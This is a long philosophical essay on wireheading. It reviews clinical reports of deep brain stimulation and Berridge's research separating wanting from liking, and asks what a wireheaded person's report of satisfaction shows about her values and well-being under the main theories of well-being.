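Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes a medical report on a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implant. At the worst times, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the two years before the report, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, compulsively drank large amounts of water and was almost completely inactive.

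At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but soon afterwards she would demand it back. Her pleas to limit it are the best evidence in the case of what she wanted. She must have expected to want the stimulator and wished not to give in, like the walker in Evans and colleagues' study who took a long detour to avoid the doughnut shop. An observer who saw only the hours she spent at the dial would not know this.

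She got some kind of pleasure from the current, at least early on. According to a later retelling, Chemical Mind's *The Erotic Button*, she called the experience "pleasant discomfort". Taken at face value, that phrase fits the rest of the case better than "pleasure" or "suffering" alone. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. Her case shows that a person can keep choosing the current without being content with it, though one case can't show how often people become addicted.

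### How researchers separate wanting from liking

The woman's case is easier to understand if people can want something without liking it. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson developed this distinction between wanting and liking partly through experiments on rats, whose liking is hard to establish because they can't report it.

Researchers estimate how much a rat likes a taste by filming its face and counting its tongue movements. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips and rhythmically sticks out its tongue, while a rat that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Apes and monkeys make similar faces, as do human babies on their first day of life. The expressions change with how hungry the animal is and what it has learned about the food, so they aren't just fixed reflexes to a chemical.

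Researchers measure how much a rat wants food by how fast it runs to get it, how hard it works for it and how much it eats. They can then alter something in the rat's brain and see which measure changes.

In one set of experiments, researchers destroyed neurons that supply dopamine to the relevant parts of rats' brains, leaving about 1% of the normal amount of dopamine. The rats would have starved if nobody had fed them. But they made the same contented faces as before when researchers put something sweet in their mouths, so they still liked food that they no longer wanted.

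Raising dopamine has roughly the opposite effect. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, one of the brain areas that rats will press a lever to stimulate. With the current on, the rats wanted to eat at least four times as much as usual. But their faces showed no more liking for sugar than before, and sometimes they gaped and shook their heads at it as if it were bitter. This is evidence against the theory that the current made food taste better.

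In another experiment, Berridge fitted the cage with a small metal rod that gave a mild electric shock when touched. Rats normally learn to avoid the rod after a touch or two. When he activated their dopamine systems, they kept returning to sniff and nuzzle it despite the shocks. It's hard to believe they liked being shocked.

Researchers can also change liking directly. Opioid drugs more than doubled rats' signs of liking for sugar when they acted on a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, part of the forebrain's reward circuit. In another part of the nucleus accumbens, the same drugs halved those signs. Berridge and Kringelbach think that intense pleasure is harder to produce than intense wanting because it requires several such spots to work together.

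People's own ratings show a similar split. Drugs that suppress dopamine can reduce how much people say they want cocaine without reducing how pleasant they say it is. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine start to gamble or shop compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure. Berridge (2018) adds in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that cocaine users will sometimes work for doses too small to feel.

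Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means this kind of pull towards a reward, to distinguish it from a considered desire such as the smoker's wish to quit.

### The human cases reread

Berridge and Kringelbach reread the reports on Heath's patients with this distinction in mind. They noticed that the claims of pleasure usually came from the experimenters. B-19's doctors never quoted him as saying that the current felt nice. The current never replaced sex for him; it made him want sex more and want more current. In their view, the electrode mostly produced wanting.

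Some more recent patients fit this reading well. In 2008 Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on people with severe depression who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. When the doctors switched on the current, one man said he noticed no change, but he remarked that he was in Cologne and planned to visit its cathedral, which he had never seen. He went the day after his operation. A woman suddenly mentioned that she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime before her depression began twelve years earlier. These patients generally couldn't tell whether the current was on, and Schlaepfer's team saw no signs of liking during stimulation.

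Another woman had an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in treating Parkinson's disease. When her doctors first switched it on, she behaved as if she were in love with two of the neurologists and tried to kiss people. Later she went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she became tense and hostile, and came to believe that her sons were plotting to take her money. This suggests that the current did not simply make her happy.

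Berridge and Kringelbach also suggest that a patient may mistake wanting for pleasure. Eagerness is exciting, and most people have never felt it without enjoyment, so they might not recognise it on its own. Wanting can also turn into anxiety or frustration when nothing satisfies it. That could explain the case of the narcoleptic man who never reached orgasm, and perhaps the anxiety of Portenoy's patient.

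One weakness of this reading is that it relies partly on what Heath's papers leave out. A psychiatrist who wrote that his patient reported pleasure may not have quoted the patient saying so. The rat experiments measure how much an animal likes food while the current is on, and Berridge and Kringelbach admit that the current could produce a pleasure of its own without making sugar taste any better. Shizgal notes that other researchers dispute their interpretation, and that several early reports on patients do describe pleasant experiences.

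Some researchers explain the pressing without appealing to pleasure. Dopamine neurons seem to fire when a reward is better than the animal expected, and this teaches the animal to value whatever it has just done. If a burst of current imitates that signal, a rat will learn to value the lever even though the lever brings it nothing. Shizgal describes the rat in this theory as the victim of "a hallucination of value". The theory does not easily explain why experienced rats still choose stronger currents over weaker ones, because with enough practice either current should have taught them to value the lever as highly as possible. A more complicated version may avoid the problem.

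Electrodes also affect many kinds of neurons at once, and different parts of the brain do different things, so one explanation may not fit every patient. Berridge and Kringelbach say that most of the published cases don't look very pleasant, but they leave open whether some electrodes cause real pleasure.

### Stimulation that patients enjoyed

Some electrodes do seem to have caused euphoria. The report *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes intrusive thoughts and repetitive rituals. She had electrodes on both sides of her brain in the region of the nucleus accumbens. When her doctors stimulated one side during the operation, she smiled with the opposite half of her face and became euphoric. When they stopped the current, the smile and the euphoria went away.

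The doctors filmed her face and measured the movement frame by frame, so the evidence doesn't depend only on her word or theirs. Her euphoria came and went with the current, which would be odd if the current had only moved her facial muscles and not caused the feeling. The half smile does suggest, though, that the current acted partly on the control of her face.

Kringelbach treated an amputee who had pain in his missing limb. Stimulating part of the man's brainstem relieved the pain and gave him deep pleasure. A brain scan taken during the stimulation showed a burst of activity in a small area of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Activity in this area closely tracks how pleasant people find things such as chocolate milk.

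Relief can be difficult to distinguish from pleasure in such cases. In 2003, in Toronto, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a former nurse whose depression had not responded to any treatment. They aimed to stimulate a region that Mayberg thought was overactive in depressed people. They told the woman not to expect anything in particular and to report whatever she noticed. Stimulation through the lowest contact on the electrode had no effect, even at 9 volts. When they tried the next contact, at 6 volts, she asked whether they were doing something to her. She described "a sudden feeling of great, great calm" and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The feeling vanished when they switched off the current.

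Her report is unusually good evidence because she spoke up without knowing that anything had changed. But Mayberg thinks the treatment removes something painful without adding anything positive. She says her patients' lasting improvement comes gradually and isn't euphoria. Another of her patients, who once had a drinking problem, went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel intoxicated. They never did, so in her case expecting euphoria wasn't enough to produce it.

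### The man who asked to be a little happier

A 33-year-old German man came closer to the woman with the implant than any of these patients. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already helped with both. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik in Tübingen tried out a series of settings with him. At each voltage, the man rated his happiness and his anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives the results:

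| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he said it was "like being high on drugs", and he broke into a huge smile. At 5 volts, the ecstasy felt almost out of control. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which left his happiness and anxiety at about normal levels and would make the expensive battery last longer.

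The next day, before he went home, he asked whether they could turn the stimulation up after all. He felt fine but thought he needed to be "a little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused.

The man made this request at 3 volts, when he felt about normal, whereas B-19 may have been clinging to a euphoria he still felt. He remembered both states and asked for more of the better one, which is roughly how Mill thought people should compare pleasures. He had found the highest setting a bit too much and asked only for a small increase, so he also had a sense of how much was enough. These facts make his request look more like a considered preference than a craving. But he had spent only a short time at 4 volts, and the current at 3 volts was still acting on his reward system when he asked.

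Synofzik told him that living in permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people's moods need room to rise and fall so that good events can feel good. Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins gave further reasons in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?" A small change in the setting can turn a healthy good mood into a manic one that damages a person's life. They argued that doctors aren't obliged to go beyond the level that treats an illness, and that patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker either. The operation and equipment can cost over $100,000, and nobody had shown that extra happiness of this kind benefits people. But they found no convincing objection in principle to using electrodes to make people happier.

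Frank objected to the pacemaker comparison because everyone is an expert on their own mood, while few people know how fast their heart should beat. She is right that the man knew better than Synofzik how 4 volts felt, but neither of them knew how the patient would behave after a month of it.

Doctors also disagree about the danger. Mayberg thinks it naive to stimulate the reward system, because patients will end up demanding "more and more current". Schlaepfer, who treats depression by stimulating a bundle of fibres in that system, said that he had never seen mania in those patients, and that when the current was too high, the worst they felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. The patient in Tübingen partly supports Mayberg's prediction, because he asked for more, though he also said that 5 volts was too much.

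### The woman who finally felt well

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys told a Dutch newspaper in 2007 about a young woman he was treating for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her compulsions didn't lessen right after the operation, but at one setting of the stimulator she suddenly felt very happy. She asked him to leave it there, because "I finally feel well". Denys answered that his job was to relieve her symptoms, not to make her happy, and he turned the stimulator off.

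Her case is simpler than the others, because she reported being happy and asked for it to continue, and Denys doesn't mention frantic pressing or harm. She had gone in for a different treatment, so she hadn't chosen this kind of happiness, though she hadn't refused it in advance as the woman with the implant had.

One could doubt her happiness because nothing in her life had improved. Her compulsions may still have kept her from working or seeing friends, so the electrode made her happy but perhaps nothing in her circumstances gave her reason to be. That matters to whether her life was going well, but it doesn't show that she was wrong about how she felt. The current might also have relieved a depression that accompanied her disorder, or made her slightly manic. Most people would see her happiness as a recovery in the first case and be more suspicious of it in the second. Denys's account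 is too brief for us to tell which it was.

### High spirits and irritability in Parkinson's patients

*Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* gives some idea of how often stimulation elevates mood. Doctors in San Francisco reviewed the records of 82 Parkinson's patients with brain electrodes who had seen their centre's psychiatrist between 2015 and 2019. Nine of them (11%) had developed an elevated mood from the stimulation. The rate among all patients with electrodes may be lower, since people whose mood has changed are more likely to see a psychiatrist.

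The review describes five of the nine, all men, and their "elevated" states were very different. Mr A, aged 73, had been calm and serene. His doctors had raised the voltage and lowered it again, and two weeks later they tried the higher setting once more. He said he felt euphoric, paced around the office, grabbed an examiner's leg and waved his arms as if conducting an orchestra. Mr D felt giddy for a few hours. Mr C was short-tempered, and punched his computer screen when the machine malfunctioned.

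Two of the men turned up the current on their own. Mr B usually did so before exercise, and then became impulsive and irritable for ten or fifteen minutes. Twice he also had panic attacks. Mr E spent ten to twelve hours a day reading about Parkinson's disease and believed he was going to solve it. After his doctors lowered the current, his mood settled but he moved less well, and he raised the current again himself.

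Mr E had a good reason, unrelated to his mood, to raise the current. For some patients, the setting that best frees their movements also disturbs their mind, and one Dutch patient had to choose between moving freely and having an undisturbed mind. If B-19 had raised the current as Mr E did, people would probably have taken it as another sign that he craved the stimulation.

### Would she be satisfied, and would she be right?

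The woman in the story resists having her implant removed. B-19 protested when his sessions ended, and Portenoy's patient demanded her stimulator back. All three behaved similarly, so the woman's wish to continue can't be our evidence that she is satisfied. The first premise also requires her to say that she is satisfied.

Denys's patient did say so, and asked to continue. The first premise therefore describes something that can happen, although the other cases suggest that it depends a great deal on the electrode's location and the strength of the current. The patients in Cologne received current in the nucleus accumbens, a well-known part of the reward system, and mostly couldn't tell that it was on. A device built to make people want it won't necessarily make them content.

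As for the second premise, Denys's patient had no apparent reason to lie, and reports like hers can be checked for accuracy. Mayberg's patient noticed a change that nobody had told her about. The man in Tübingen smiled when he gave his highest rating, and his anxiety fell as the voltage rose, then shot up when the voltage went too high. The simplest explanation for such cases is that people are describing a feeling the current really gives them. Berridge and Kringelbach's suggestion that patients mistake eagerness for pleasure is a serious possibility for B-19, but it seems implausible when someone reports great calm. This leaves open what a sincere and accurate report would prove about the person's values.

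Most of these reports cover minutes or hours, but the effects of stimulation seem to change over time. The woman who fell in love with her neurologists became suspicious and hostile as the stimulation went on. Portenoy's patient found the current pleasant at first, and her worst years came later. The woman in the story gives her report after a month. It could be accurate then and false a year later, unless the device also prevents such changes, as the story assumes. The man in Tübingen might have shown what several months of great happiness are like, but his doctor refused to turn up the voltage, and he eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

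## What a wireheaded person's report of satisfaction is evidence of

Suppose the woman's implant works as advertised. A month after the operation she says that she is satisfied, and she means it. Her statement could be evidence that the current feels good, that she now values the life it gives her, that she valued such a life before the operation, or that this life is good for her. The argument from satisfaction treats these four claims as one.

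A wireheaded person's report of satisfaction supports a claim only to the extent that she would be less likely to give it if the claim were false. If she would give the same report either way, it is no evidence for the claim.

### Whether the current feels good

A wireheaded person's report of satisfaction is the best evidence we have of how the stimulation feels. She is the only person who can feel it, and she would probably say something else if the electrode were in the wrong place, so an engineer could learn a lot about whether he had placed the electrode correctly by asking her.

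In *Pleasures of the brain*, Berridge explains how a patient might mistake wanting for pleasure. Robert Heath's patients often told him "I feel good", and repeated it when he pressed them for details. Heath thought most people would struggle to describe pleasure any better. Berridge accepts this but points out that wanting is just as hard to describe. He conjectures that if an electric current switched on only a person's wanting, the people and things around her would suddenly seem brighter and more attractive, and she would feel a strong urge to press the button again. She might well say she felt good, because she would have no better words for it.

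Specialists long made the same mistake. Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues believed until the late 1980s that wanting and liking necessarily went together, and that only their own results with rats changed their minds.

Berridge also argues that people have no direct access to the brain processes behind their feelings and have to interpret them. In one experiment, researchers showed people a happy face too briefly for them to notice. The participants reported no change in how they felt, but then drank more of a fruit drink and rated it more highly. This suggests that people can miss a faint emotional reaction, but it is much weaker evidence that someone could be wrong for a month about whether she was in bliss.

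The surgeon could learn more by asking whether she feels calm or restless, and whether each moment is pleasant in itself or mostly makes her expect that the next one will be. If she says she is calm and has no urge to turn the current up, wanting alone is unlikely to explain her report.

### What satisfaction questions measure

"I'm satisfied" can mean more than "this feels good". Surveys commonly ask people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, Plant (2025) explains that being satisfied in this sense seems to include both a judgement that one's life is going well and a pleasant feeling about it. A person could make the judgement without having the feeling. For example, a gloomy philosopher might judge that his work made his life worthwhile but feel no pleasure at the thought. To answer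 the survey, he would also have to decide what level of satisfaction counts as a 7.

Each of these ingredients can change the answer. *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (Adler, 2013) draws on a review by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Fritz Strack. People said they were more satisfied with their lives as a whole if they had just found a dime on a copying machine, or if the German football team had just won a championship game. In another study, people's satisfaction with their lives was strongly correlated with how often they went on dates, but only if the researchers asked about dating first. Before they answer, people think of only a few things about their lives and stop when they have enough to form an opinion.

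Mood also affects which things people think of. Cheerful people more easily notice the ways their lives are going well. If the implant keeps the woman permanently cheerful, she may rarely think of her failing business when someone asks about her life. She could then answer sincerely and still overlook something she would count against her life if she remembered it. Adler calls this an evaluation error. He distinguishes it from miscommunication, in which a person judges her life correctly but her answer expresses something else, perhaps because she thinks the surgeon is asking about her mood.

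People also use rating scales differently. In a study of health ratings, Peter Ubel and colleagues told one group that 100 meant "perfect health", a second that it meant perfect health for someone their age, and a third that it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. The first two groups rated their own health similarly, and the third rated theirs lower. Apparently people who hear "perfect health" think of perfect health for their own age. In another study, people in several countries read descriptions of characters who had trouble moving around. They mostly ranked the characters in the same order but disagreed about whose difficulty to call "severe" and whose "extreme".

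A person may therefore change her scale when her life changes. The economist Bernard van Praag asked people which incomes they would call "bad", "sufficient" or "very good", and found that people who earned more gave higher figures for "very good". Adler notes that few studies have followed the same people over time, so most of the evidence that a person's scale changes during her life is indirect.

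He shows why they matter with an imaginary man called Howard, who rates his satisfaction at 7. Later Howard has less money but more of something else he wants, say cleaner air, and he again says 7. He could give the same answer because the cleaner air was worth exactly the income he lost, because he now uses the numbers differently, or because he has started to care more about air and less about money.

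Suppose the woman rated her life at 7 before the operation and 10 after it. She may feel better. She may also have stopped caring about her business, so that its troubles no longer lower her rating. Or the bliss may have changed how she uses the scale. If she now reserves 10 for what the current makes her feel, she might rate her old life at 3 in retrospect, although she rated it at 7 at the time. Someone who treated the 3 as accurate would conclude that she had been miserable without noticing.

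Satisfaction answers still have some use. Plant cites a finding that people who had said they were more dissatisfied with their jobs were more likely to leave them. Adler grants that most people know roughly how healthy they are and how things stand with their friends, so their satisfaction plausibly gives some indication of whether they are getting what they want. But he thinks surveys that ask people directly what they would choose are better evidence of their preferences. Asking that question doesn't settle the woman's case, because she has already answered it and her answer changed.

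### What she values now

A person can be satisfied with a state and still care a great deal about something it lacks. Adler's best example is a study by Dylan Smith and colleagues of people with colostomies, whose waste leaves the body through a surgical opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. The researchers compared them with former patients whose bowels worked normally again. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives, and the current patients' moods were if anything slightly better. But on average the current patients said they would give up 16% of their remaining lives, or four years out of 25, to return to perfect health.

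An observer who saw only the satisfaction scores would conclude that a healthy bowel hardly mattered to these patients. Their willingness to give up years of life suggests they wanted to be healthy, not just to feel as healthy people do. Adler doesn't consider this conclusive, since the patients may have wrongly expected a cure to make them much happier.

The surgeon could also ask the woman whether she would switch off the current for a year if her daughter fell ill and needed her full attention, and whether she would choose an implant for her daughter. If she said yes to the first question and no to the second, she would be satisfied with the implant but would still value other things more. If she would keep the current on whatever happened to her daughter, her ranking of what she values has changed a great deal.

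Even then, we would know only what she prefers while the current is running, and the current may also affect how she reflects on her preferences. Portenoy's patient both demanded her stimulator and begged others to limit it, so her demands were a poor guide to what she would stand by. The woman's approval of the implant would be better evidence if it lasted after a few weeks with the implant switched off, once any withdrawal had passed. Without such checks, her report of satisfaction is some evidence of what she now values, but better evidence of how she feels.

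### Whether she valued it all along

The report is weakest as evidence of what she valued before the operation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 20% chance that she had always valued a life of constant stimulation, despite what she said when she refused it. The implant is so good at making people content that she would have a 98% chance of reporting satisfaction if she had always valued such a life, and a 97% chance if she hadn't. Her report should therefore raise the observer's estimate only from 20% to about 20.2%.

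Imagine a thousand women in her position. Two hundred of them valued such a life all along, and 196 of those say they are satisfied. Of the 800 who didn't, 776 say the same. So out of 972 satisfied women, 196 had always valued the life they now lead:

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.97) ≈ 0.202.

The observer's estimate has risen only from 20% to 20.2%, because he could have predicted before the operation that she would almost certainly report being satisfied.

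Now suppose that the device was more likely to satisfy people who had wanted that kind of life. Of the same thousand women, 90% of those who had valued it report satisfaction, but only 30% of the others do. The satisfied women then include 180 who had valued such a life and 240 who hadn't, so the observer's estimate that she had valued it rises from 20% to about 43%. She still probably hadn't, but her report is now evidence that she had.

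Her report is uninformative even if it is sincere, because the implant satisfies both kinds of women almost equally often. In the first version of the story, all 972 women may be telling the truth about how they feel. The better the device is at producing contentment, the less its users' contentment shows about what they wanted before.

A defender of the argument from satisfaction could reject the figure of 97% on the grounds that women who never wanted the bliss might be more likely to resent it. Patients' reports do vary a good deal, but as far as anyone can tell, they vary with the position of the electrode and the strength of the current, not with what the patients had cared about beforehand. If implants like the woman's existed, researchers could check by comparing people who had been eager to have one with people who had refused. If both groups were equally content, researchers couldn't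 tell from a person's contentment whether that person had wanted the implant.

### Ordinary satisfactions also have causes

It might seem unfair to distrust the woman's report because a device caused it, since every feeling of satisfaction has some cause in the brain. A good night's sleep, falling in love and antidepressants can all make people feel more satisfied. If a physical cause were enough to discredit a report of satisfaction, we would have to reject every such report.

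A report of satisfaction can be evidence of what a person values even if it has a physical cause. It isn't evidence if the cause would have produced the same report whatever the person valued. If a man who didn't want to try sushi ends up liking it, his liking is informative because sushi doesn't please everybody, and he would have said so if he had hated the taste of raw fish. Similarly, a promotion satisfies someone who wanted more responsibility but may dismay someone who was hoping to work less.

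Some ordinary causes of satisfaction are more like the implant. Finding a dime seems to raise people's satisfaction with their whole lives, but nobody takes this as evidence that they had wanted a dime all along. Some people are cheerful by temperament and would be content almost anywhere, so their contentment shows little about whether they have what they value. The implant differs from these causes mainly in degree. People who find a dime or have a cheerful temperament can still become less satisfied when something goes badly wrong, whereas people with a device that guarantees constant pleasure may not.

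If the woman's satisfaction dropped when her daughter was in trouble and recovered when the trouble passed, it would still be some evidence of what she cared about. If she stayed exactly as satisfied after her business failed and her daughter stopped speaking to her, we should attribute her answers to the current.

A report of satisfaction can also be informative when its cause is artificial. Suppose a wireheaded person's implant only stopped a pain that she had been trying to get rid of for years. Her satisfaction would not be surprising, and her visits to doctors would already be good evidence that she had wanted relief. Antidepressants are often like this, since many people who take them have asked for help.

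### Whether she is well off

The main theories of well-being differ on what makes a life go well, so they differ on what her report shows about whether the implant is good for her.

On a preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Adler stresses that this is different from *feeling* satisfied. If a woman wants her husband to be faithful, her preference is unmet if he cheats on her and hides it well. The woman with the implant wanted to bring up her daughter. If the girl's grandparents now have to do it, that preference is unmet too, however contented the mother is.

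A simple version of the theory counts every desire and adds up how well each is satisfied. Plant describes an objection by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone injects you with a drug that makes you wake up each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You have plenty of the drug, so you satisfy the desire at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though going without for more than an hour would hurt. On the simple version, your life has improved, because you now have a strong desire that you satisfy every day. Hardly anyone would want to become addicted for that reason. The simple version also implies that an implant would improve the woman's life if it made her want more current and then supplied it.

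Parfit therefore considered counting only "global" desires, which are about one's life, or part of it, as a whole. This solves the problem of the drug, because people who think about their lives as a whole don't want to be addicted. But we can't apply it to the woman until we decide whether to use her present ranking or the one from before the operation, when she preferred her old life.

Adler defends preference theories by arguing that people can sensibly want things other than experiences, such as health, liberty, knowledge, friendship and lifelong ambitions. He writes that it would be astonishing if the only sensible reason for wanting to master the cello were how it would make one feel. Under a preference theory, we can believe a cellist who says she wants more than the feeling, and we can also believe someone who has thought about it carefully and says he simply wants to be a wirehead.

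Life-satisfaction theories give more weight to the report, because they hold that a person's life goes well if she judges that it does by her own standards. A simple version implies that the woman is well off, provided she is judging her life as a whole and not just describing a pleasant feeling. The theory is appealing because it makes her the authority on her own life. If she has considered the matter and is content, nobody can tell her that she has the wrong career or pleasures.

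Plant objects that this gives her too much authority. He imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters in life is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, so his life is going as well as possible. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, which he is not. The theory implies that his life went from the best possible to the worst overnight, although only his opinion changed. It also implies that people could make their own lives go perfectly just by deciding that they did, with no need to fall in love or find a better job.

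A defender might answer that people can't really change their standards at will. Plant replies that a theory of what well-being *is* should give the right answer in imaginary cases too. The woman's case makes the objection more pressing, because an implant might change standards that people can't change by choice. If engineers could build a device that made people judge their lives to be perfect, the simple version would count it as the greatest improvement in human welfare ever made, even if nothing else in anyone's life got better.

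L. W. Sumner, whom Plant treats as perhaps the leading defender of such theories, avoids this by adding two conditions. A person's satisfaction counts only if it would survive her learning the relevant facts, and only if it is her own, meaning roughly that she formed it normally and not through manipulation. The woman probably meets the first condition, since she knows about the implant, but she fails the second if the current makes her approve of her life. So Sumner can accept that she is sincerely satisfied and still deny that this makes her well off.

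Plant thinks these conditions don't rescue the theory, because a well-informed person whom nobody has manipulated could still decide that her life was going well on the grounds that Paris is the capital of France. He is right about that case, but the second condition gives a clear and plausible answer about the woman. It's less clear what Sumner should say about a volunteer who studied the implant for years, chose it freely and now approves of it only because it is on.

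Plant also argues that a life-satisfaction theory is really a theory of global desires, because people can judge how their lives are going only by comparing them with the lives they want. If so, both theories require choosing between her two rankings. He also objects that young children and some animals can't judge their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that nothing could be good or bad for them, which is hard to believe of a baby in pain.

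Objective-list theories count some things as good for people whether or not they want them or feel satisfied with them. The lists usually include pleasure, along with things like knowledge, friendship and love. On these theories, whether the implant has improved the woman's life depends on facts that aren't in her report. It has given her a great deal of pleasure, and may have made her life better if she still looks after her daughter, sees her friends and runs the business. If she has dropped all of them, it has probably made her life worse, despite her satisfaction.

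Objective list theories can explain how a person could be sincerely content and still badly off. On these theories, neither she nor an engineer can improve her life just by changing her opinion of it. As Plant says, hoping that you have love and knowledge doesn't give you either. But defenders of these theories have to justify the items on the list and explain how to weigh them. They also have to accept that something can be good for a person who has never wanted it and gets nothing from it, which is often difficult to believe.

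### The hedonist's answer

The woman fares best under hedonism about well-being. If only pleasure and pain matter, and the implant gives her constant pleasure without harming her later, she is very well off, probably better off than anyone has ever been. A hedonist cares about her report because it is good evidence that she feels pleasure. On this view, her judgement that her life is going well has no special authority, and the satisfaction she takes in it is only one pleasant feeling among many.

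Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, notes that his objection about deciding to be well off does not apply to hedonism, because nobody becomes happy merely by wishing to be. A hedonist must accept that an implant could make her well off, but many hedonists would welcome that. They can say that people recoil from wireheads because they imagine someone starving beside a lever.

Gómez-Emilsson (2016) develops this reply in *Wireheading Done Right*. He agrees that the known methods go wrong. Amphetamines and opioids have less effect each time, and withdrawal brings the opposite of what the user wanted. Too much of a calming drug, for example, leads to lasting anxiety. He thinks electrodes avoid both problems, but that some people who have them stimulate themselves constantly and neglect everything else. In his view, people do this when they are suffering, and can leave the button alone when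 they already feel good. If so, Portenoy's patient, who was in severe chronic pain, is a poor guide to what a healthy person would do. The clinical cases can't confirm his view, because they come from people who were ill.

He also thinks that an intense, energetic euphoria can shrink a person's idea of who she is. Someone who can normally imagine herself in 2059, and saves for her retirement, may on methamphetamine think of herself only as the person enjoying the next few hours. A wirehead in that condition might stop caring about her future. If that shortened or spoiled her life, even a hedonist would consider it a serious problem.

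*Wireheading Done Right* proposes varying the pleasure as a solution. An imaginary couple, Leona and Link, are energetic and motivated in the morning, creative and "spiritual" in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. Genetic engineers have rewired them so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens their response to itself and makes the next kind easier to feel. They are always happy but never feel compelled to stay in one state. They can still learn, work and make other people happy, and they say they have more control over their lives than before.

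This is a much more attractive life than the one most people imagine when they hear about wireheading. It might even satisfy the woman who refused the implant because of her daughter and her business, since she could keep both. But nobody knows how to build such a brain, and according to the essay, the research will probably cost billions of dollars. Leona and Link's report that they feel more in control has the same weakness as the woman's report of satisfaction, because they also give it after someone has redesigned their reward systems.

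The example is also difficult for hedonists to use because much of what makes the couple's life attractive is that they go on learning and taking part in the world. One reason the essay gives for keeping these abilities is that wireheads who produced nothing of use to others could lose out to ruthless competitors who don't care about happiness. On a strict hedonist view, learning and work are good for Leona only if they lead to more pleasure. If she could get as much pleasure from lying still for the rest of her life, with no risk of being disturbed, she would be no worse off. Readers who prefer the busy version may be responding to goods that a hedonist doesn't recognise.

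Still, a hedonist can call the woman well off without claiming that she ever valued the state she is in. If pleasure is good for people because of how it feels, it is good for her whether or not she wanted it, just as a vaccination can be good for a baby too young to want it. The hedonist can accept that she understood the offer, cared more about her daughter than about pleasure and made no mistake about her own values. He can even accept that nobody has ever valued constant stimulation. He would say only that she gave up something very good for herself when she refused, as parents often do for their children. He needn't approve of whoever put the implant in, because doing a person good against her will can wrong her.

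## How people come to endorse what they opposed

The woman refused the implant and now approves of it. Her approval is a later endorsement, meaning approval of a change by someone who opposed it beforehand or would have done. Later endorsements also happen outside the thought experiment, and researchers have tried to count them. Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives far higher than healthy people expect, and some psychiatric patients who resisted going into hospital say afterwards that they needed to be there. But people come round for different reasons, and only some of those reasons would mean that the woman had been wrong about her own values when she refused. (Whether coming round justifies what someone did to her is a further question.)

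### Disabled people who rate their lives highly

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why many disabled people report a good life when most outsiders think their daily lives are undesirable. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. People's answers depended on whether they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and had good relationships with those around them.

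Healthy people expect life with a severe disability to be much worse than people living with one report. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) cites a 1994 study in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of their emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected an average or better quality of life if they became quadriplegic themselves. Gill helped to compile these findings for Not Dead Yet, a group that opposes assisted suicide, so the list may favour encouraging results, though the gap is still very large.

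People who rate their lives as a whole may claim to be happier than they are. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis*, instead measured people's moods at particular moments in their daily lives. They found no evidence that patients on dialysis, who rely on a machine to clean their blood, were less happy than healthy people, which healthy people failed to predict. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the patients also thought they would have been in a much better mood if they had never had kidney disease. Unless these patients would have been unusually cheerful without the disease, they had not learned from living with it how little it affected their mood.

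These studies show that people often cope better than others expect, but not that they endorse what happened to them. A dialysis patient can be in a good mood all week and still want new kidneys. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery*, a review of interview studies, reports that people came to see a stoma (a surgical opening for waste) as something they had to accept to survive. Someone can accept a stoma for that reason and still wish they didn't need it. The studies also compare different people, since healthy people made the predictions and ill people gave the reports.

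### Patients with locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites a survey by Jacob Gipson and colleagues in which 35.8% of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn if they were in this condition, and another 38.9% were unsure.

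In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their lives on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before locked-in syndrome. This scale made patients less likely to compare themselves only with others who were equally ill. Of the 65 patients whose answers the researchers analysed, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or more, which the researchers counted as happy, and their median was +3. The other 18 (28%) had a median of −4.

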